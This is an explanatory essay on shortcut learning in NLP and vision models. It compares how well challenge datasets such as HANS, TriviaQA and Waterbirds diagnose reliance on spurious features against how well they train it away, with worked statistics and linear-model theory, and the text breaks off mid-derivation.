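# Whether a dataset that exposes shortcuts is also a dataset that trains more robust models

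## How a dataset can reveal a shortcut and how it can train one away

Machine-learning models sometimes reach the right answers by relying on features that merely accompany those answers in the training data. A well-studied case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", so the right answer is yes. A model can reach that answer by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

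These two routes give different answers when the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". The words still match, but the first sentence no longer implies the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced HANS, a test set built around such pairs, and used it to test four models trained on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with about 393,000 training pairs. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%.

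MNLI itself explains much of the failure. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full overlap where the answer is yes and only 261 where it is not, so the crude rule is right about nine times in ten. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that crowd workers may have reused words from the first sentence to save effort. Ordinary fine-tuned models still had the problem in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), where they answered yes to 94.7% of HANS pairs, although yes is correct for only half.

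HANS is a challenge set, a test set built so that a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. Such examples reveal when a model relies on the shortcut, and training on them might stop it from doing so. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) calls this using a challenge set as a "treatment tool", as opposed to its traditional use in evaluation.

There is an obvious way for the cure to go wrong. Suppose the corrective data contained only pairs in which overlap misleads. Every correct answer would be no, and a model could get full marks by always answering no. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, warn that training on a set so heavily skewed to one answer produces high scores on that set and low scores on the original data. Yet the same lopsided set would work perfectly well as a test of models trained elsewhere. (HANS avoids the trap by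 including equal numbers of both answers.)

### Terms

An example's label is its correct answer. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Many researchers call these "spurious features". An intended feature keeps its relation to the label wherever the task is posed.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Shape is the intended feature, but the network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

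A shortcut can also exist in the data without a given model using it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's use of it. In MNLI, the word "never" is unusually common in pairs labelled as contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested whether models use patterns like this by editing each pattern out of the text, keeping the meaning, and checking whether the model's prediction changed. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, relied on several patterns linked to contradiction, but RoBERTa, a closely related model trained on the same pairs, did not.

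A dataset's diagnostic value is how well scores on it show which models rely on shortcuts, and how much. To be useful for diagnosis, it needs examples on which the shortcut and the intended feature give different answers, and which are not so hard for other reasons that every model fails them. Its training value is how much less a model relies on shortcuts after training on it than after training on the same amount of ordinary data. This is harder to achieve, because the examples have to make the intended feature the easiest remaining way to get the right answer, and what the model learns from them has to carry over to other kinds of examples.

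Much of the evidence on these two values comes from extractive question answering, in which a model must mark the part of a passage that answers a question. One question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. In the passage, John Elway won that game at 38, so the model should mark "John Elway". The standard dataset, SQuAD, is a large collection of such questions. Its known shortcuts include picking words that appear near the question's words in the passage, picking an answer from the first two sentences, and favoring short answers.

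Corrective training is usually fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Researchers then test the result in-distribution, on data from the same source as the training data, or out-of-distribution, on data from a different source. The shortcut may still work on data from a different source, just as photographs of cows from a second website still mostly show grass. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) notes that if two question-answering datasets share a shortcut, a model that relies on it can score higher out-of-distribution while being more fragile.

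### Measuring reliance

A more direct approach is to split a test set by the shortcut itself. Mikula and colleagues write a short program that computes a number for every question, such as how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word. A threshold on that number divides the questions into those the shortcut solves and those it does not. The model answers both groups. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, then report the relative drop in accuracy:

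relative drop = (accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails) ÷ accuracy where the shortcut works

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Shortcut works | Shortcut fails | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before corrective training | 90% | 72% | 20% |
| After training on dataset A | 80% | 72% | 10% |
| After training on dataset B | 90% | 81% | 10% |
| After training on as much ordinary data | 90% | 76.5% | 15% |

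Before any corrective training, the model loses 18 of its 90 points when the shortcut fails, a relative drop of 20%. Training on dataset B halves this drop and improves accuracy on some questions. Dataset A also halves it, but only by making the model worse on the easy questions. Mikula and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the harder group alongside the drop.

The questions that a shortcut cannot solve may also be harder for everybody. Several people had answered each question in SQuAD's validation set, so Mikula and colleagues could score the human answers against one another on the same two groups. Humans showed a considerable gap only for answer length, and most models relied on that feature about as much as humans did. Pushing a model's gap below the human one would mean little. The method also covers only shortcuts that somebody has already thought of and written a program for.

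Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by planting the shortcut themselves. They added the word "honestly" to Yelp restaurant and shop reviews with a probability that rose with the star rating, from 0% for one-star reviews to 100% for five-star reviews. They then made a second test set with these probabilities reversed. BERT predicted the star rating correctly for 63.4% of reviews in the test set that followed the training pattern and 36.4% in the reversed set. A drawback of this method is that the shortcut is artificial.

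Splitting also works on existing benchmarks for large language models. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, a rule based only on shared words and negation answers 71.8% of the test items correctly. The remedy was to re-score every model, without running it again, on the items where the rule cannot help.

The strongest models, though, can score so high on both groups that the gap almost disappears. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) wrote new inference pairs that none of their eight language models could have seen. The models scored 98 to 100% on pairs in MNLI's style and 93 to 98% on pairs written without the best-known cues, so they can evidently draw the inference without those cues. But when the researchers deleted all the nouns from the MNLI-style pairs, accuracy fell 11 to 28 points less on those that a simple classifier could solve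 from the second sentence alone than on the rest. The difference was statistically clear for seven of the eight models. The sample is small (168 such pairs, most checked by a single volunteer), but the result suggests that models can score highly on intact pairs while still making some use of the cues.

### Where to test after corrective training

Once a model has trained on corrective data, researchers can test it at four distances from that data. For a model trained on HANS-like pairs, these would be:

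- the same set: unseen pairs made from the same sentence patterns;
- new examples of the same shortcut: pairs in which overlap misleads, but with other grammar, other vocabulary and another author;
- a held-out shortcut, one that appears in the test but in none of the corrective training data, such as the link between "never" and contradiction;
- ordinary data: the regular MNLI test.

A gain on the same set is the easiest to get and the hardest to interpret, because the corrective data can have its own shortcuts. The quarterback question above comes from a challenge set that adds a misleading sentence to the end of every passage, in that case one about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model can therefore do well on this set by ignoring the last sentence, without getting any better at reading. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a set meant to test reasoning about numbers, where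 three simple rules get more than 80% right.

A model can learn from corrective data and still fail on examples outside the range that data covers. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, trained BERT on inference pairs about "more than" and "less than" with numbers from 30 to 49. The model did well on new pairs in that range, but its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79, or from 200 to 299, stayed below 70% after 20,000 training examples, even though the sentence patterns were the same. If it had been tested only on the familiar range, it would have seemed to have learned to compare numbers.

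There is also little reason to expect a gain on a held-out shortcut. Pairs that penalize reliance on overlap contain no evidence about the word "never", and a model that stops using one shortcut can still use the others. For the gain to carry over, the model would have to learn something more general, such as attending to the whole input when one cue stands out.

Accuracy on ordinary data also matters, because corrective training can lower it. The shortcut helped the model on ordinary examples, and the corrective data may look so different that the model gets worse at the original task. Rozen and colleagues found that training on their number pairs lowered accuracy on MNLI by up to 6.5%.

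### Why the comparison needs a control group

Any further training gives a model more practice with the task's format and more examples in general, and either could raise its score on a challenge set. Measuring a dataset's training value therefore requires a control group trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. In the invented table, training on dataset B cuts the relative drop from 20% to 10%, but training on the same amount of ordinary data cuts it to 15%, so B's training value is 5 percentage points, not 10.

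Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, an experiment on models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They collected 124 shortcuts, such as answering "rainy" because the image shows an umbrella, although the sun is shining. Each shortcut had an original image and ten generated images in which the same cue misleads. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the generated images for most of the shortcuts and tested them on original images for the rest. They trained control models on ordinary questions from a pool the same size as the full set of generated images (1,240).

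| Fine-tuning data | Held-out shortcuts: Llama | Held-out shortcuts: Qwen | Ordinary questions: Llama | Ordinary questions: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Misleading images | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |

Ordinary questions account for about 7 of the 38 points Llama gained on held-out shortcuts, and for none of Qwen's gain. Each test used only about 25 original images, so the 7 points could be noise, but a margin of more than 30 points over the control group is hard to attribute to chance or extra practice.

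It is less clear what the models learned. Yang and colleagues suggest that they learned a general skill of looking past a dominant cue, and interpret the losses on ordinary questions as a sign that models need shortcuts to do well there. Another possibility is that the models learned to distrust whichever answer looks most obvious, which could have helped them in training because the most prominent cue in every corrective image points to a wrong answer. That habit would transfer to held-out shortcuts built in the same way, but it would hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The control group lost only one or two points on those questions, so further training alone does not explain the losses.

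### How researchers make datasets that expose shortcuts

The simplest way to build a dataset that exposes shortcuts is to write sentence templates and have a program fill in the nouns and verbs, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS. People can also edit an existing example just enough to change its correct label, which gives a counterfactual pair. In adversarial data collection, people write examples that a given model gets wrong, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis describe how annotators produced the inference dataset ANLI this way. Filtering keeps only the existing examples that reveal shortcuts. Yang and colleagues filtered 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly down to 124. Reusing a dataset that somebody else collected for the same task takes the least effort. Štefánik and colleagues used such datasets and found that a dataset that helps uncover shortcuts does not necessarily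 help train more robust models.

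## A direct comparison across six question-answering datasets

Štefánik and colleagues reached that conclusion by using six question-answering datasets twice, once as tests and once as training data. Besides SQuAD, they used AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat particular models, and NewsQA, which asks about news articles. NaturalQuestions contains questions that people typed into Google. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with documents that a program found to contain the answer, and SearchQA pairs quiz questions with snippets from a search engine. (AdversarialQA is a different dataset from the one with the misleading sentence about Jeff Dean.)

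### Scoring the datasets as tests

The researchers compared ten models trained on SQuAD. Five were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the researchers trained the other five. They measured each model's relative drop on SQuAD's validation questions for five shortcuts. A model might favor short answers, answers near the question's words, answers that repeat words from the question, or answers that share rare keywords with it. It might also choose the first name of the right type in the passage, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "who".

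The models' average reliance on the five shortcuts gave one ranking, and their scores on each dataset gave another. On this approach, a dataset has high diagnostic value if the models that score best on it also rely least on shortcuts.

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how well two rankings match. It looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) ÷ all pairs

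The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models make 45 pairs. For example, the two rankings disagree on ELECTRA-Large and DeBERTa-v3-Large, because ELECTRA-Large relies less on shortcuts but scores slightly lower on TriviaQA (47.90% against 47.98%). For TriviaQA, 40 pairs agree, 4 disagree and 1 is a tie, so the correlation is (40 − 4) ÷ 45 = 0.80, or 0.81 with the usual correction for ties.

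Štefánik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 in their chart but 0.87 in their summary table. For AdversarialQA, the chart has 0.76 and the table 0.78. Both sets of numbers appear in the August 2025 preprint and the version published that November. The paper's model rankings yield the chart's values, so the table is probably wrong on these two. The order of the six datasets is the same either way.

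### Scoring them as training data

For the other half of the comparison, the researchers trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured how much each copy relied on the shortcuts, again using SQuAD's validation questions. The second and last columns below are from their summary table, and the third is a count from their published rankings.

| Dataset | Diagnostic value (τ) | Disagreeing pairs of models, out of 45 | Average relative drop after training on it |
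|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 4 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 5 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 6 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 20 | 3.22% |

TriviaQA is the best of the six datasets at exposing shortcuts, but a model trained on it relies on them almost five times as much as one trained on SQuAD. NaturalQuestions is the worst at exposing shortcuts, but a model trained on it relies on them about as little as one trained on SQuAD. AdversarialQA is good for both testing and training, and SearchQA is poor for both.

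If SQuAD represents ordinary data, AdversarialQA has a training value of only 0.38 percentage points (3.17 − 2.79), and NewsQA has a training value of 0.08 points. The model trained on AdversarialQA still relied significantly on three of seven known shortcuts, and the model trained on NewsQA relied significantly on four.

### How closely the two columns agree

Štefánik and colleagues see "no clear relation" between a dataset's quality for testing and for training. They did not calculate a correlation between the two. The calculations below are not in their paper but use the data in its table.

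In 10 of the 15 pairs of datasets, the better test is also the better training set, so τ = (10 − 5) ÷ 15 = 0.33. Four of the five exceptions involve TriviaQA, and the fifth is the pair of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions. Without TriviaQA, the better test is also the better training set in nine of the ten remaining pairs, and τ rises to 0.80.

Six datasets are too few to conclude from a τ of 0.33 that the two qualities go together and TriviaQA is an exception. If the qualities were unrelated, chance would produce a τ at least that high about 23% of the time. That probability falls below 5% only when τ reaches 0.73, which allows at most two disagreeing pairs. A comparison this small could also easily miss a real relation, so the table shows no clear relation but is weak evidence that none exists.

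Dropping TriviaQA after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. Dropping any other dataset instead gives a τ between 0.20 and 0.40. If the two rankings of the six datasets were unrelated, there would still be about a one-in-seven chance that removing one dataset would raise τ to 0.80 or higher.

The other reason is that τ doesn't account for the size of the differences. AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SQuAD and NaturalQuestions all have relative drops between 2.79% and 3.22%, yet pairs among these four make up six of the nine agreeing pairs behind the figure of 0.80. The large differences are between these four and the two poor training sets, TriviaQA and SearchQA. Of the eight pairs that compare one of the four with one of the two, three agree and five disagree.

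The correlation could plausibly be positive, zero or slightly negative. If the measurements are sound, TriviaQA is a good test but a poor training set, while NaturalQuestions is a useless test but an acceptable training set. Either case would be enough to refute a rule that the two qualities always go together, but it could not establish how often a dataset has one without the other.

### How sound the measurements are

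The diagnostic scores of the four best tests differ little. The ranking by TriviaQA scores has 4 disagreeing pairs of models, and the ranking by SQuAD's own validation scores has 6, so a slightly different choice of ten models could reorder these four datasets. The other two datasets have 16 and 20 disagreeing pairs, so their position below the top four is much less likely to change with the choice of models.

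Most of the agreement also comes from the weaker models. BERT-Base, the most reliant on shortcuts of the ten, scores lowest on SQuAD, TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA. Among the four least reliant models, the TriviaQA ranking agrees with the reliance ranking on two pairs, disagrees on three and has one tie, so it is little help in choosing between good models. ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model, comes first on only one of the five out-of-distribution datasets, SearchQA, which has a τ of only 0.25. T5-Large comes first on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, although it loses an average of 4.65% of its accuracy when a shortcut fails, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large.

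How well a dataset tests for a shortcut also depends on the shortcut, which a single average doesn't show. The ranking by AdversarialQA scores correlates closely with reliance on nearby question words (τ = 0.82), but much less with reliance on shared keywords (0.38) or answer length (0.24).

The training column also has problems. The most serious is that all the reliance measurements use SQuAD questions. Earlier researchers had found the five shortcuts mostly in models trained on SQuAD. A model trained on SearchQA may have learned others that occur only in SearchQA, and these would go unmeasured. SQuAD's validation data also determined when training stopped for every model, so the same questions were used to help select the models and then to evaluate them.

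Testing on SQuAD may also exaggerate reliance on shortcuts in models trained on other datasets. The relative drop divides the gap by the model's accuracy on the easier questions, so a gap of 9 points is a 10% drop for a model that gets 90% of those questions right but a 15% drop for one that gets 60%. A model trained on trivia will probably do worse on SQuAD overall, which would make the same gap look larger.

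Differences in answer type could have a similar effect. Answers to trivia questions are mostly names and other short phrases, so a model trained on them may fail on SQuAD's longer answers simply because it wasn't trained on long ones. This could matter a good deal because answer length contributes the most to the average. For RoBERTa-Large trained on SQuAD, the relative drop is 12.08% for answer length and between 0.21% and 5.11% for the other four shortcuts. Humans also had more trouble with long answers.

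An earlier experiment by Mikula and colleagues removes some of this doubt. They trained RoBERTa-Large on SQuAD, AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, and measured the gap in percentage points, without dividing it by anything. Training on TriviaQA increased reliance on every shortcut they had found in the SQuAD model, so the result does not depend on answer length alone or on the division. AdversarialQA was the only alternative to SQuAD that lowered reliance on every shortcut for which the model's gap exceeded the human one. They also mention a randomised trial in which adversarial questions produced models that did worse on other datasets. The two experiments share an author, a method and SQuAD's validation questions, so the later one only partly replicates the earlier one.

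Both experiments retrained only one architecture, and Mikula and colleagues ran each training only once, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary between runs. Štefánik and colleagues report an average drop of 3.17% for RoBERTa-Large trained on SQuAD in their summary table, but 3.93% in their detailed results. The table may average over all seven known shortcuts and the detailed results over five, in which case the order of the datasets is unaffected. But if the two figures come from separate runs, the variation between runs is larger than any difference among the four good training sets. Using 3.93% in the table would lower τ from 0.33 to 0.20, or from 0.80 to 0.60 if TriviaQA is excluded.

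The six datasets also differ in size, passage length and format. The comparison does not hold the amount of training data constant, as a proper measurement of training value would. Any of these factors could explain the small differences among the four good training sets, but the fivefold difference between TriviaQA and SQuAD is harder to explain this way.

### Why a good test can be a poor training set

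Štefánik and colleagues looked for an explanation in dataset size, passage length and format. They found no feature that reliably separates good training datasets from bad ones, but they noticed that the two worst datasets for testing have unusual formats. SearchQA's passages contain markers between search snippets, and NaturalQuestions' passages contain in-text references.

They hypothesize that a model trained on SQuAD has never seen such markers, so its score depends mainly on how well it handles them. Two models could therefore rely on shortcuts equally and still score very differently. A model that sees the markers during training can get used to the format, so they need not do any harm.

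Something similar happens in tests of social bias. Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, masked 10% of the objects in test images or slightly blurred the backgrounds. Neither edit was related to gender, but bias scores for models that generate text about images changed by up to 175%.

The format hypothesis fits NaturalQuestions well, since that dataset is a poor test but an acceptable training set. An experiment could check the hypothesis by removing the markers and scoring the ten models again. But the hypothesis does not explain TriviaQA, which is the most important case for the claim that a dataset can have one of the two qualities without the other.

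TriviaQA's high τ may have little to do with shortcuts. Training on TriviaQA makes a model rely more on the shortcuts found in SQuAD, which suggests that those shortcuts also work on TriviaQA's questions. If so, using them should raise a model's TriviaQA score, yet the less reliant models scored higher. Those models are also generally larger and more accurate, and a better model tends to do well on almost any question-answering dataset. TriviaQA scores could therefore correlate with shortcut reliance only because both depend on general ability.

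A theoretical argument supports this reading. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which an out-of-distribution test can reliably detect shortcut reliance. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the original data should not strongly predict accuracy on the new data, because some models score well on the original data by using a shortcut that fails on the new data. But most leading benchmarks show a strong positive correlation between the two, known as "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks cannot show whether removing a shortcut helps.

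In the question-answering experiment, the rankings by SQuAD and TriviaQA scores agree on 39 of the 45 pairs of models. By this standard, TriviaQA is a doubtful test of shortcut reliance, although it comes first in the table. Its τ would help predict which of these ten models rely on shortcuts, but it might fail for two equally capable models that differ only in their shortcuts, which is the comparison needed to tell whether corrective training has worked.

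TriviaQA and SearchQA may be such poor training sets because of how they were made. In the other four datasets, people marked where the answer appears in the passage, whereas in these two a program matched known answers to text that contains them. Some of those passages may include the right words but no evidence for the answer, so a model could learn to look for a likely name and ignore the rest. Štefánik and colleagues do not list this difference among the features they examined, and two datasets are too few to confirm that it matters.

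### Benchmarks that favor different correction methods

Datasets vary just as much in diagnostic value when researchers compare shortcut-removal methods instead of finished models. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined the results of 22 training methods on image and text benchmarks.

A typical benchmark is Waterbirds, in which a model must tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, so the background is a shortcut. Researchers divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

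In published results, the best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains only a network's final layer on a small balanced set of images. DFR came second to last on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in settings such as grass or water. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must fail on it, in the sense that accuracy differs noticeably between groups.
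- Different correction methods must get different scores.
- It must agree with similar benchmarks about which methods are best, and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with reweighting, which gives each example a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. The few water birds on land then count for as much in training as the many on water. The measure, K, compares how well the two models predict the correct labels in the worst group:

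K = log (probability of the correct labels under the reweighted model ÷ their probability under the ordinary model)

A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32, while NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which suggests that the difficulty of NICO++ comes mostly from something other than the shortcut. As a check, the researchers built a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32. K depends on the model as well as the data, since a shortcut will not mislead an architecture that can barely detect it.

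ImageNetBG, a benchmark about image backgrounds, failed all three criteria. MNLI, with its pairs grouped by whether they contain negation words, met the first two but failed the third. The verdict on MNLI is shaky because Bell and colleagues calculated its K with BERT and most of the others with an image model, and they warn against comparing K between the two models. They also stress that they are criticizing the use of MNLI for a purpose its creators did not intend.

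They recommend calculating K for one's own data and using the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets against two alternatives, which were choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks and choosing the one with the best average over only the valid ones. Using the closest benchmark was best or tied for best on five of the eight datasets. The gains were modest. On Waterbirds, for example, it scored 86.7%, compared with 84.8% for averaging over all benchmarks. On one dataset, following the advice lowered the score by almost 4 points.

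*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) helps explain why benchmarks favor different methods. It argues that Waterbirds and similar benchmarks have simple shortcuts whose relation to the label changes sharply between training and test. Methods that use group information do well in these conditions, but they have less signal to use when the changes are subtle and spread over many features.

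In the same paper's experiment on colored digits, increasing the amount of training data alone made the methods harder to tell apart. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69.0% and the better of two correction methods reached 74.5%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0% and 91.5%, so the gap shrank from 5.5 points to 1.5.

A dataset can also be too similar to the training data to help in choosing a method. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods for image models when data is scarce and the shortcut is very strong. They deliberately kept the shortcut in the validation data, as would happen in many real projects, so very few validation images went against it. This made choosing among methods and tuning their settings unreliable.

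A benchmark with low diagnostic value overall may still contain a good test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used out-of-distribution benchmarks for groups of examples on which accuracy on the original data stops predicting accuracy on the new data. They found such groups, which the benchmark-wide average had concealed, and the examples in them shared recognizable features.

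## What simple models of learning predict

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found groups of examples within larger benchmarks that make good tests because the usual correlation does not hold in them. A model trained only on these examples could still learn the wrong pattern, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose one model always uses the intended feature and gets 90% of examples right. Another uses the intended feature with the same accuracy on a random half of the examples and follows the shortcut on the rest. Which model scores higher depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the test.

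| Test examples where the shortcut works | Model that never uses the shortcut | Model that uses it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 0% | 90% | 45% |

The top row is like an ordinary test, which cannot distinguish the two models. The gap is widest when the shortcut always gives the wrong answer, because a model that used only the shortcut would then score zero. Chou and Hoang (2026) point out in *When Data Imbalance Helps* that a score near zero indicates a shortcut, since a model that had learned nothing would be right about half the time.

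Training data needs a different mixture, in which the shortcut carries no information about the label but every intended feature does.

### How many counterexamples to add

Take 10,000 training examples with two equally common labels and a cue that points to the right label in 9,000 of them. Now add m counterexamples, in which the cue points to the wrong label, and split them evenly between the two labels. The cue is then right in this share of the data:

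share = 9,000 ÷ (10,000 + m)

| Counterexamples added | Following the cue is right | Doing the opposite is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 18% |
| 4,000 | 64% | 36% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 30% | 70% |
| Counterexamples alone | 0% | 100% |

At 8,000, the cue is uninformative. Beyond that, it becomes informative again in the opposite direction, and a model trained only on the counterexamples can score perfectly by reversing the cue, without using the intended feature.

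VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about images. Its creators divided an existing dataset so that the link between a question's opening words and its answer differs between training and test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) shows that answers common in training after a given opening tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa, and that many published methods exploited this inversion. Those methods could score well on VQA-CP by favoring answers that were rare in training after the same opening words, which would not help on data where the opening words and answers are unrelated.

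A researcher could also reach 50% without collecting 8,000 new examples, either by discarding 8,000 of the 9,000 examples that agree with the cue or by counting each of the original 1,000 counterexamples nine times. Discarding leaves only 2,000 examples, while reweighting makes the result depend heavily on the 1,000 counterexamples.

A few counterexamples are not always enough to stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, even though the intended feature can explain them and the shortcut cannot. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves this for max-margin classifiers, which separate the two classes with the widest possible gap. Training such a classifier amounts to finding the smallest weights that achieve a given gap. When counterexamples are rare, using the shortcut with a small correction for the exceptions can take less total weight than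 fitting all the data with the intended features. The proof shows that the shortcut must then receive a large weight. Its weight must be small when fitting the counterexamples takes nearly as much total weight as fitting the whole dataset.

But balance does not guarantee that a model finds the intended feature. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to tell whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted how many of 30 training runs ever reached perfect accuracy on a test in which the cue always gave the wrong answer.

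| Cue agrees with the label in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The smaller network behaved as the mixing example suggests, but the larger one did best when trained on the most unbalanced data. According to Chou and Hoang, the larger network quickly learned the cue. The examples that fit the cue then produced almost no error, so the network learned almost nothing more from them, and the counterexamples, which still produced errors, dominated the rest of training. With balanced data, the larger network learned neither the cue nor the sum.

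The task is artificial, the networks are tiny, and the result depends on how hard the task is. When Chou and Hoang used only numbers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, the larger network succeeded in all ten runs with balanced data. The experiment still shows that balanced data is not always best, because making a shortcut useless during training helps only if the model can learn the alternative.

### Why editing examples can remove a shortcut

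Counterfactual pairs automatically bring the cue's accuracy to 50%. If an editor changes each of the 10,000 examples just enough to flip its label and leaves the cue alone, the cue predicts the correct label in 9,000 originals and 1,000 edited copies, which is half of the 20,000. This works whatever the cue's original accuracy was, and nobody has to know what the cue is.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gave an early theory of why such data should help. In its simplest causal model, an intended feature causes the label, and a shortcut shares a common cause with that feature. If the intended feature is measured perfectly, a linear model gives the shortcut no weight. If the measurement is noisy, the shortcut becomes useful as a second source of information. For example, if every effect and every variance in the causal model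 equals 1, then measurement noise with a variance of 1 lowers the weight on the intended feature from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on the shortcut from 0 to 0.2.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect features a neural network learns from limited data act like noisy measurements. Editing the intended feature removes its correlation with the shortcut, so a model trained on the edited data should not rely on the shortcut even when the measurement is noisy. They describe the analysis as speculative, since real text does not come neatly divided into features.

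Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a similar model to ask what happens when editors change only some of the intended features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under their assumptions, all the intended features can be combined into one score, r, and all the shortcuts into another, s:

r = y + noise

s = y + noise

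The two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. In the training data, the two scores predict the label equally well. At test time, r keeps its relation to y, but s may not.

Ordinary training fits the linear rule with the smallest squared error, which is (r + s) ÷ 3. This rule uses the shortcut, s, because combining two noisy scores cancels some of the noise. The rule r ÷ 2 is less accurate on the training data but does not depend on the shortcut.

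A complete edit shifts r by −2y, so r now points to the new label, while the shortcut score s is unchanged and still points to the old one. Across the originals and copies together, s is unrelated to the label, and the best linear rule becomes r ÷ 2, which is exactly the robust rule.

### What happens when edits are incomplete

Joshi and He illustrate the problem with a premise about a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The original second sentence, "The two children near the lady are eating something", follows from the premise. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the sentence no longer follows. The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it looks useless for predicting the label, although changing it to "three" would also have made the sentence false.

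In the linear model, this means dividing r into an edited part, r₁, and an unedited part, r₂. Let a be the edited part's share of the intended evidence, which in the original notation is the squared norm of the edited features' mean. Then:

r₁ = a·y + noise with variance a

r₂ = (1 − a)·y + noise with variance 1 − a

When the label flips and r₂ stays the same, r₂, like the shortcut, is unrelated to the label in the combined data, so its weight also falls to zero. The model learns r₁ ÷ (1 + a), which leaves out the rest of the intended evidence as well as the shortcut.

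Joshi and He's Proposition 1 compares this loss with the harm from the shortcut. In the test data, the shortcut is unrelated to the label, and a model's error is the average squared difference between its prediction and the robust rule's prediction, r ÷ 2. They conclude that partial edits are worse than no edits when a is below about 0.767, but the proof in their appendix contains a mistake, and the correct threshold is 0.5.

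For ordinary training, the difference from the robust rule is r/6 − s/3. On the test data, r² averages 2 and s² averages 1, and the two scores are independent, so:

error without edits = 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6

For partial edits, the difference is r/2 − r₁/(1 + a). Squaring it gives three terms:

- r²/4 averages 1/2.
- r₁²/(1 + a)² averages a/(1 + a), because r₁² averages a(1 + a).
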